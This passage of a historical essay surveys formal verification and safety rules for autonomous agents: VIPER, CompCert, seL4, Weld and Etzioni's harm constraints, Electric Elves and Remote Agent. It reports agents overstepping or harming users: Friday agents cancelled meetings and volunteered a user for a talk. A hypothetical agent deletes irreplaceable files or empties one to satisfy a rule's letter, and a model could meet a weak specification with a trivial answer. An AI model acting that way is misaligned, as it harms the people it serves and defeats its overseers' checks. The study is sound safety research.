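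Fetzer's paper drew many angry letters to the *Communications of the ACM*, which had published it. The logician Jon Barwise picked out the more thoughtful ones in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier and two colleagues replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that if Fetzer's argument worked against programs, it would work against all of physical science. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides. They thought verifiers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation of why a program behaves correctly, when a proof is only evidence that the program will.

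Barwise agreed with Fetzer that no theorem is directly about a physical machine, but pointed out that no theorem is directly about a bridge or a planet either. Engineers understand computers unusually well because they built them, so a proof about a mathematical model of a computer is better evidence than most applied mathematics provides. Barwise worried more about the gap between proving a program correct and proving a whole computer system correct. A proof of the program shows that it carries out a given algorithm, but a proof of the system would also need a model of its surroundings and users, including what the users believe about the program and want from it. Barwise considered this much harder than modelling the solar system.

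Peter Ladkin's post *Fetzer* (2019), from the same mailing-list discussion as Crocker's, briefly refutes the most literal form of Fetzer's claim of impossibility. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is always true, such as "the output is 7 or it is not", then every real program on every real machine provably meets it. But nobody would want such a specification. The useful replies concede Fetzer's point about certainty and defend the value of verification as evidence.

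Perhaps few verifiers ever claimed such certainty. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, noticed that Barwise had quoted Hoare's remark about deduction without the words "in any given environment". Dudley also complained that Fetzer had quoted selectively from a later essay, in which Hoare called computers "mathematical machines" but went on to say that all the actual evidence was against this description. Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants at Cambridge, argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's case works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He adds that testing has its own weakness, because a program can work perfectly until it meets one particular combination of inputs, whereas a short drive reveals a good deal about how a car will behave on other roads.

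### The VIPER affair

While the letters were arriving, a real product raised the question of how much the word "proof" could cover. The British Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors were causing deaths, so its research station at Malvern designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a microprocessor that people could verify. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped whenever it detected an error, such as an arithmetic overflow or a memory that failed to respond. In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

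The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level specified how each instruction changes the memory and the registers, which are the processor's small internal stores. The major-state level broke each instruction into a sequence of events, the block level described units such as the one that does arithmetic, and the gate level gave the circuit. A full proof would have linked the top level to the gates. Brock and Hunt reviewed every link for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991).

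| Levels compared | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | Proof by hand at Malvern | Invalid, because the major-state description contained errors |
| Top and major state | Machine-checked proof in HOL | Complete after six months and over a million steps, but no later proof used it |
| Top and block | Machine-assisted analysis in HOL | Unfinished |
| Block and gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

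Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the work in HOL. The completed proof was more limited than it sounds. Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that it treated the arithmetic unit as the same black box in both descriptions and did not examine its internals. The block-level analysis did examine them. Cohn worked out the effect of every instruction but did not finish comparing the results with the top level, partly because nobody had yet developed the necessary theory of operations on bit strings.

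The simulation reduced the number of tests by marking some inputs "unknown". If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test with that other input marked "unknown" replaces two. This method removes few tests for arithmetic, where almost every input matters. The Malvern team therefore checked the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices, and relied on ordinary engineering argument for how the slices fitted together.

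Even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered some of VIPER's main safety features. The top-level specification omitted resetting the processor and halting it when memory failed to respond, so no proof against it could show that either worked. The specification also did not define what VIPER's arithmetic meant, so, as Brock and Hunt pointed out, a programmer could not use it to prove that the addition instruction adds two signed whole numbers.

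The marketing did not reflect any of this. One advertisement promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification, and another stated that the designers had proved that the gate-level design conformed to it. Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a chip or its designers' intentions, only about descriptions of them. Her own proofs had exposed errors in the top-level and major-state descriptions that the chips did not have. One of these errors would have made the processor check the previous instruction, not the current one, for illegal codes. The manufacturers had evidently worked from different documents, and the chips were already in production when she started. Since mistakes in the verified descriptions had not reached the chip, Cohn questioned how much the verification protected it. She also once swapped two line names while translating the designers' diagram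 into logic. The proof still produced plausible results, and she noticed the mistake only by chance.

Cohn wrote that the advertisement's claim about the gate-level design could be called false, depending on how one reads "proven". Brock and Hunt judged the claims of formal verification "unfounded". John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to their report Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct, but he remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. His team had repeated the gate-level checks in 1989 with a better method, which confirmed everything except some comparators with too many inputs to analyse.

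By then customers were complaining. Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER to control railway signals and crossings, threatened legal action for misrepresentation against the ministry and Charter Technologies, which held a licence to sell the technology, according to a press report that Windley (1990) forwarded to other researchers. Charter then sued the ministry. The ministry defended itself in Parliament by saying that it had verified VIPER "by the best methods available", that the Cambridge criticisms concerned the rigour of the mathematical proof, and that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991). Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case, and by June an MP was asking the ministry about its dealings with the liquidators, according to Hansard.

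In 1987, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and colleagues predicted that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a proof. He followed the VIPER dispute in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), and the announcement of a later talk at Princeton University (2003) describes it as the first litigation to centre on the meaning of mathematical proof. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) distinguishes formal proof, which rests on the authority of logic, from rigorous argument, which rests on that of mathematics. Cohn and the NASA reviewers judged VIPER by the logicians' standard, under which the proof was unfinished. The ministry spoke as if a careful argument backed by simulation were enough, which is closer to what De Millo and colleagues said mathematicians accept. MacKenzie warned that commercial and regulatory pressures tempt people to claim more certainty than verification provides.

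His reading explains how honest people could disagree, but it does not make the advertisements accurate, because a check that may have missed some cases is not a proof by either standard. As far as the public record shows, VIPER worked, so the guarantee was false only in its description of the evidence.

### Verified software in service

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998. Matra Transport developed its safety-critical software with the B method, in which programmers start from an abstract model with a condition that must always hold, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They refine the model step by step into code, and prove at each step that the new version conforms to the previous one. The software had about 86,000 lines of code and required about 27,800 proofs. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported in *Météor: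 A Successful Application of B in a Large Project* (1999) that testing after the proofs found no errors in the proved software, and no published account has reported one since.

The proofs held only if the data about the track and the trains, the tools that translated B into the programming language Ada, and the hardware were all correct. Matra took precautions against faults in these, such as using a special processor that attaches check codes to data to detect errors. It stopped testing individual modules but still tested the whole system. De Millo and colleagues might have seen dropping the module tests as an example of the Titanic effect, but their doubts about scale, at least, did not hold here, partly because keeping trains apart is a far simpler requirement than paying a railway's staff.

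The evidence for line 14 comes from people who helped build it. CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, was tested by outside researchers trying to find bugs. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs and looked for compilers that mistranslated them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, with some in every compiler they tested, including CompCert.

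Yang and colleagues found wrong translations in the CompCert compiler that came from an early stage the proof did not yet cover. They also found a fault in the proof's assumptions. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, although that instruction cannot hold a number below −32,768. The formal model of the processor left out this limit, so a valid proof still allowed an invalid instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. After six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong translations in the verified middle part of the compiler, although they had found bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested.

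The third example is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Paulson asked Klein what was left to test. What remained included the code assumed to be correct, configurations the proof does not cover, speed and timing, and whether the kernel's functions do what their designers intended. Paulson concludes from seL4 and CompCert that people do not find bugs in verified code.

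That is true only relative to the model, as Smith would have expected. The main seL4 proofs do not model how long operations take. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that use timing differences inside processors to read secret data, and seL4's developers, like other developers, had to add defences. This was a model gap, because the C code still met its specification while the processors leaked information in a way that the proof's model of hardware did not include.

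DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested seL4 in practice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. A *red team*, experts hired to attack the system, easily took over the original versions of the programme's vehicles. Researchers then rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, with verified components. On the Little Bird, they let the red team control one compartment of the on-board computer from the start, which ran ordinary, unverified software. In six weeks the attackers crashed that compartment but could not get out of it or disturb the flight controls.

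The result is impressive because the attackers knew the system well and had a realistic goal. But it covers only the attacks that one team tried in six weeks, and it concerns a property that suits proof unusually well: software in one compartment cannot affect another. DARPA (2025) now claims much more broadly that its tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" across nearly all present and future military systems. Such a proof can exclude only the vulnerabilities that its specification and its model of the hardware describe. DARPA's claim omits that condition, so it has the same fault as the VIPER advertisements.

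Today's chip designers can be more careful about what they claim. Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the company lowRISC have proved that CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with built-in memory protection, performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions, according to Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox*. The announcement in IoT Insider adds that nobody should rely on a single verification technique.

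### Sixteen bugs around verified code

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each spreads data over several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports the 16 bugs they found by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results to users.

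| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system, network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Tools that check the proofs | 2 |
| Verified protocol | 0 |

The absence of known protocol bugs is a real achievement, since such bugs are common and very hard to find by testing. But a bug outside the proofs' boundary could lose a user's data just as one inside it could. The eleven bugs in the connecting code arose because the proofs assumed that files and networks behave more simply than they do. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, most of these are implementation or model gaps. The two bugs in the tools are more worrying in principle, because a faulty checker can approve a false proof.

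Comparing these systems with the successes suggests that a guarantee holds up when it covers a narrow, exactly stated property and the system has a controlled interface with its surroundings. Line 14, CompCert and seL4 each had such a property: trains stay apart, a translation keeps its meaning, a kernel does what its specification allows. The distributed systems did too, but they lacked a controlled interface. The trains on line 14 run in their own tunnels, with platform-edge doors to keep people off the track, and the HACMS attackers had to go through a kernel designed to confine them. Verdi and its counterparts had to handle whatever an ordinary operating system did.

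The successful projects also published their assumptions, so outsiders knew where to attack, and CompCert's and seL4's developers could extend their proofs to some of the parts they had first taken on trust. Cohn's papers stated VIPER's assumptions, but the advertisements that customers read left them out. Engineers choose to verify the things that are easiest to specify, so these projects provide little evidence of how well verification would work on software that is harder to specify, such as a payroll system.

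### When AI writes the proof

Most software has never been formally verified because the proofs take so much work. The seL4 project took roughly 20 person-years, and its proof is about 20 times as long as the code. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post on the microkerneldude blog, reproduces a table that gives proof-to-code ratios between 5 and 15 for several later systems, but presents it as an example of misleading statistics.

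Language models are reducing the labour much faster. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, and 27 per cent in Lean, which requires more detail. This weakens the objection of De Millo and colleagues that verification takes too much effort and that every change to a program means starting again. A model can redo the proof overnight, and the checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote it.

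Proving software correct still requires a specification. The benchmark included one in each question, so its success rates measure how often a model satisfied the specification, not whether the specification captured what a user would want. Given Smith's first attempt at a specification for factoring, a model could answer every request with 1 and the original number, and supply a valid proof that it had met the specification.

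## 1994–2002: Planners with built-in rules against harm

The verified kernels and compilers each did one job, which their developers could specify in advance. A planning program chooses its own actions for whatever goal a user sets, so nobody can review its behaviour beforehand. In *classical planning*, the textbook version of the problem, a programmer describes the world as a set of facts and lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that turns the initial facts into ones that satisfy the goal. Any such sequence counts as a solution, however much damage it causes.

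In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington gave two examples of agents doing harm while carrying out their tasks. A robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent brings disk use below 90 per cent, as instructed, by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni thought society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and they took Asimov's First Law as their starting point.

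Weld and Etzioni considered several existing approaches. Designers could score every state of the world and have the agent look for the best plan, but in the worst case the agent would have to examine every possible plan. They could make the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but such proofs took too much computation. They could also carefully engineer a simple reactive agent to behave safely, but they would have to repeat the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni instead limited users to two kinds of rule about harm that a planner could check with little computation.

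### Dont-disturb and restore

A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition C that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ be the facts at the start and Wⱼ the facts after the plan's jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The formula requires every instance of C that was true when the agent received its order to still be true after each action. The agent does not have to repair existing violations, so if C states that outsiders cannot read any of a user's files, and they can already read one, the agent may leave it that way.

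Ordinary rules about behaviour can contradict each other in ways that no algorithm can detect in every case. Dont-disturb rules never conflict, since a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. Weld and Etzioni added that even dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is legal, and that it stops the agent from changing whether P is true of anything. Taken literally, however, their definition makes this rule protect nothing, because "P and not P" is never true at the start. To get the effect they described, the planner has to treat P(x) and ¬P(x) as separate rules.

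A *restore* rule is weaker, and makes the agent clean up after itself. A plan for the goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

The rule constrains only the final state Wₙ, and it does not apply where the goal requires C to be false. Under restore(compressed(f)), for example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them but must recompress them afterwards.

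Dont-disturb rules override the user's goal, as the First Law overrides human orders, and the goal overrides restore rules. The agent must therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable documents, but it should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

### Freeing disk space without losing files

For the agent with the full disk, Weld and Etzioni wrote the rule dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), which requires anything that starts out on a backup tape or on the disk to remain in at least one of the two places. Suppose the planner is considering deleting a document called paper.tex.

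Before adding any action to a plan, the planner runs a *violation test*, which compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb rule and returns the condition under which they conflict. Deleting paper.tex makes "paper.tex is a file" false, which breaks the rule if the document is not on tape, so the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The planner could add the action if the test returned "false", meaning that no conflict was possible. Here, it must use one of four repairs.

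- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, there is nothing to fix. This would apply if the agent had created paper.tex itself earlier in the plan, but the document was there from the beginning.
- *Confront*: if the effect happens only under some condition, the planner adds a subgoal to make that condition false first. Moving a file, for instance, destroys another file only if the target folder already has one of the same name. Deletion has no such condition.
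- *Evade*: the planner adds a subgoal to ensure that the condition returned by the test will be false after the action. Here, the agent copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
- *Refuse*: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

If the tape drive works, the agent can archive the paper and then delete it. Otherwise, it must find something else to delete, or refuse the request if there is nothing else.

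The violation test is fast, because its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. For some actions whose details the planner has not yet settled, the test returns too broad a condition, so the planner may miss a safe plan but will not accept an unsafe one. The rules can still slow the whole search, and Weld and Etzioni warned that the planner might never stop.

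Their procedure for restore rules has no comparable guarantee. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then tries to add steps that clean up afterward. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one whose effects can't be reversed, it does not go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

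### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee for dont-disturb depends on standard assumptions of classical planning, which Weld and Etzioni listed. They assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and is the only cause of change. They also assumed that its actions are indivisible and that their effects are deterministic and completely predictable. Small changes to the disk example violate each of these assumptions.

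Suppose the agent's records show that paper.tex is on tape, but last night's backup stopped halfway. Deleting the file passes the violation test, so the agent destroys the only copy. This is a perception gap, because the planner's symbol "written to tape" does not match what is on the tape.

Harm can also occur when the agent's records are right but someone else is changing the files. For example, the agent copies paper.tex to tape at 2:00, the author saves three new pages at 2:05, and the agent deletes the file at 2:10, losing the new pages. This is a model gap, because the planner's model doesn't allow for anything happening between the copy and the deletion.

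Finally, suppose nobody else touches the disk, but 1 in 100 tape copies silently fails. An agent that archives and deletes 200 documents will lose two on average. Reading the tape back before each deletion would catch these failures. A classical planner has no reason to include that step, because in its model copying always works.

Weld and Etzioni also required each action's description to list every fact that the action changes. If copying to a full tape overwrites its oldest contents and the copy command's description omits this, the agent will destroy one backup while making another.

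Even if every assumption holds, the agent can destroy the paper's contents by emptying paper.tex to free the space instead of deleting it. The empty file would still exist, so "paper.tex is a file" would stay true and the plan would satisfy the rule. To close this specification gap, a user would have to notice it and add another rule about the contents of files.

Weld and Etzioni offered their scheme as an illustration of the technical problems involved, not as the "right" way to design agents or formalise the First Law, and thought it raised more questions than it answered. They did not know whether rules of this kind were a good way to represent harm, how the safety of agents related to the safety of software in general, or whether an agent could weigh one harm against another without heavy computation. They also wanted guarantees about resources, since an agent has to use some to do its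 task but should not use them all. They thought the most important question was how to relax the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that nothing else changes the world.

Weld and Etzioni made only a start on the other half of the First Law, which forbids harm through inaction. One could extend the rules to cover other people's actions, so that the agent would try to stop a user from deleting unsaved work. But the agent does not know what the user is trying to do, and might tidy up while the user is still working. They expected people to find such an agent extremely annoying. If it could observe only part of its world, it might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

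### Electric Elves

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) was one reply to the call to arms, from researchers who used their own agents. They argued that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety that may go beyond what the agents' designers thought of. They presented an algorithm for enforcing users' own rules, proved it correct, and reported results from real use in Electric Elves, a team of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its office routine. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) gave a fuller account in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*.

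Each person had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could postpone a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer the user to give a talk, and order lunch. It tracked some users with a GPS device attached to a handheld computer. The hard part was deciding when Friday should act alone and when it should ask its user, because users knew their own intentions but disliked interruptions and often did not answer.

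In the first version, Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each decision along with what the user wanted, and a standard algorithm turned these records into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. A second tree determined whether to ask the user. When Friday asked and got no answer, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Once the agents were running around the clock, this version made four memorable mistakes:

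- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The researchers replaced the trees with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each, and the probability and the reward or penalty of each result. An algorithm uses the model to compute a *policy*, which assigns to every state the action with the highest expected total reward. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states and included the chance that a user would reply, which depended on where they were. Replies took about five minutes on average when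 the user was at a workstation and an hour on the handheld computer.

Friday could now plan several steps ahead. For example, it could ask the user, postpone the meeting once to allow more time for an answer, and then decide alone. In a simplified calculation for a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then waiting indefinitely had an expected value of −277, compared with 14.8 for acting alone and 41.9 for asking first and taking back control of the decision after a while. The designers also set an infinite penalty on a fourth postponement, which ruled it out.

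Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues reported that none of the four mistakes recurred after the change. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving at meetings a minute or two ahead of time, in case Friday treated them as late. This is a good record, but the designers assessed it themselves, and most of the improvement came from penalizing bad actions. A high enough penalty makes a cancellation unlikely in this model, but still possible.

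### What the users' rules guaranteed

The safety constraints were stricter. Users could forbid Friday from entering certain states or taking certain actions in them, or require it to do so. Some users forbade it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them before acting in situations where they knew they would always answer.

A forbidding constraint requires the probability of ever reaching a given state, or of taking a given action there, to be exactly zero. A requiring constraint sets the corresponding probability to one. To enforce these constraints, the algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states. Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30 and the user has forbidden moving it to noon. The algorithm rules out postponing it by half an hour. If Friday's only option at 11:45 were to postpone by another 15 minutes, the algorithm would also rule out moving the meeting to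 11:45. The shields that researchers later built for learned agents use the same kind of reasoning.

Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the computed policy from a given state has zero probability of breaking a forbidding constraint if and only if the algorithm has marked that state as safe. A matching theorem covers the requiring constraints. The proof depends on which state changes the model treats as possible, not on how likely they are. If designers estimate a 60 per cent chance that a user will reply within five minutes and the true figure is 30 per cent, Friday may make poor decisions, but it will still never reach a forbidden state. If they leave out a change that can really happen, the guarantee no longer applies.

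When no policy can satisfy every constraint, the algorithm still returns a policy, and the agent can use the marks to warn the user of the conflict. But the algorithm treats all violations of forbidding constraints as equally bad. So a policy with a one-in-a-million risk of breaking one such constraint ranks no better on this measure than a policy certain to break five, and the algorithm chooses between them by the requiring constraints and then by expected reward.

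Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, this approach assigns probabilities to the effects of actions and allows for some changes that the agent does not cause, such as the user walking to another room. It still assumes that the agent knows its current state. It also plans for one agent at a time, and Scerri and colleagues left to later work how a Friday should allow for what the others might do. A user's rule against lunchtime meetings bound that user's Friday, but presumably a colleague's Friday could still move the same meeting to noon.

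The constraints also made planning faster. When the researchers combined ten constraints from all the users, they eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28 per cent. Weld and Etzioni had tried to define harm in general terms, but now each user decided what counted as harm. That is reasonable for meetings and lunch, because users know what they dislike and a mistake does little harm.

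### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

In May 1999, NASA gave a planner control of a spacecraft. Deep Space One had been launched the previous October to test new technology, and one of its twelve experiments was a program called Remote Agent. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed sequence of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals. A planner turned these into a schedule that satisfied the operating constraints in its knowledge base, an executive carried out the schedule, and a third component diagnosed faults. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes how they would handle a camera that did not respond. The executive would try switching it off and on, then request a new plan from the planner. If the problem was too serious, the software would wait for help from Earth.

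The engineers protected the spacecraft with more than the planner's constraints. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) reasoned that, given this safeguard, Remote Agent could do damage only by using too much memory, processor time or communication capacity, or by issuing improper commands. They tested the first risk by making the software use up those resources on purpose. For the second, engineers reviewed the commands it issued in the expected scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

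A planner can respect all its constraints and still be useless if it does not finish in time, as Weld and Etzioni had warned. Remote Agent's planner began to have this problem in early 1999, after the team had to fit a six-day scenario into two days. The earlier tests had also assumed that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the worst cases and wrote new tests, which indicated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times. They prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

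Two years earlier, a separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the executive with SPIN, a *model checker*. A model checker explores every state that a finite model of a program can reach and, if a state breaks a stated property, produces the sequence of steps that led there. Model checkers are especially useful for programs that run several tasks at once, because some faults appear only when the tasks take turns in a particular order, and testers cannot control that order.

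*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks, and checked two properties. The first was that every task releases its locks (its claims on parts of the spacecraft) before it ends. The second was that a task stops if a condition it depends on stops being true. They found five errors. Four broke one of the two properties, and the fifth made the program do some work twice. The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors.

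One of the errors was in a task that sleeps until something changes on the spacecraft. Before sleeping, the task checks a counter for any changes since its last check. If a change occurs after the check but before the task falls asleep, the task misses it. The group suggested putting the check and the wait into a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, it failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called *deadlock*. The rest of the software was working and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so controllers collected what information they could and then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. By late afternoon the team had found the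 cause. A signal had arrived just after a task checked for it and before the task went to sleep, so the task missed it. The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground.

The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur and allowed a new six-hour scenario to run that Friday on the uncorrected software. During that run, a supporting program failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent's information about the spacecraft was wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment completed its remaining objectives. JPL announced the result in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). Nayak and colleagues believed that NASA had become more willing to fly autonomous systems. The abstract of a talk by Ron Garret, *The Remote Agent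 Experiment* (2012), calls the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" and states that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

Over a weekend shortly after the deadlock, the Ames group tried to find the fault without help from the flight team. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled those lines in Java, which a new tool translated for the SPIN model checker, and by Sunday they had reproduced the deadlock. The group knew from the start that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and people in both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997. SPIN confirmed what they already suspected from reading the code.

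Havelund and colleagues gave two reasons why their first analysis had missed the fault. It was meant to evaluate the method, so they had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. And programmers wrote the faulty code only after that analysis had ended. Even if the 1997 work had proved the original code correct, the new code would have been outside the proof's scope. The new code lacked the critical section that the group had recommended in 1997 for the sleeping task.

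## 2006–2026: Ethical governors for armed robots

From 2006, two American research groups tried to use explicit rules to control robots that might kill people. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a robot to prove that an action was permissible before taking it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to design a governor that would check each decision to fire against the laws of war.

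### Robots that need a proof before they act

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello start from an ethical code that people choose and write in English. Logicians translate the code into a *deontic logic*, which has symbols for what an agent ought to do. They add general truths about time and events, and facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot may take only actions it can prove permissible. If its theorem prover can't settle a question, the robot stops and people investigate.

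The example is set in an intensive-care ward in an imagined 2020. One robot cares for a patient on life support and could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot cares for a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate codes and checked whether each could be proved to ensure proper care for both patients. Only one could, and it obliges the first robot to maintain life support and the second to deliver the drug on time.

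That proof is short because the researchers assumed that the robots carry out their strict obligations. It shows that the code is the right choice among the four, but not that a real robot would follow it. To follow it, a robot would have to recognise that pulling out a particular cable counts as ending life support. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that nobody in the field had yet tackled this problem of giving an ethical reasoner the correct input.

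Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged three problems themselves. One is speed, though they expected provers to cope with the four million formulas that a large application might need. Another is that the method can't work where people are unable to state an ethical code, and they advised against using robots in life-or-death situations of that kind. The third problem is that people break rules, which they illustrated with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

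1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones does not operate.

All four statements can be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. These conclusions contradict each other, and in this logic anything follows from a contradiction. One person's lapse could therefore disable the safeguard, because a robot reasoning from the four statements could prove any action permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues were adapting other deontic logics to avoid this.

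### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin's argument began with how people behave in war. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

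Arkin did not expect robots to behave perfectly, but he was convinced that they could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It has no anger or fear, and may one day have better sensors than a person and combine information faster. It could also report crimes by the soldiers it works with.

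This is a prediction about how often robots and people would break the law, not a guarantee. The governor, which Arkin prototyped with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, was the part of his design that came closest to a guarantee.

### How the governor decided

Arkin named the governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and blocks any forbidden attack.

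The governor needs two kinds of input besides the proposed action, and the first is evidence. The robot's perception system labels each possible target, for example as a combatant, with a degree of certainty. The governor combines these labels with maps and mission data to produce logical assertions such as "target is discriminated" (identified with enough certainty) and "target is within the kill zone". It recalculates these assertions every time the robot proposes an action.

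The second input is a set of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the *rules of engagement* (orders on when a force may fire), while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The design requires two people to authorise any change to the laws of war in the robot's long-term memory. Rules for a particular mission go into a separate short-term memory. Arkin's plans called for deontic logic, but the prototype used simple combinations of true-or-false statements. For instance, its rule protecting cultural property applies when the target is discriminated *and* is close to a cultural landmark.

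Once a commander has authorised lethal force, the governor applies four tests in order:

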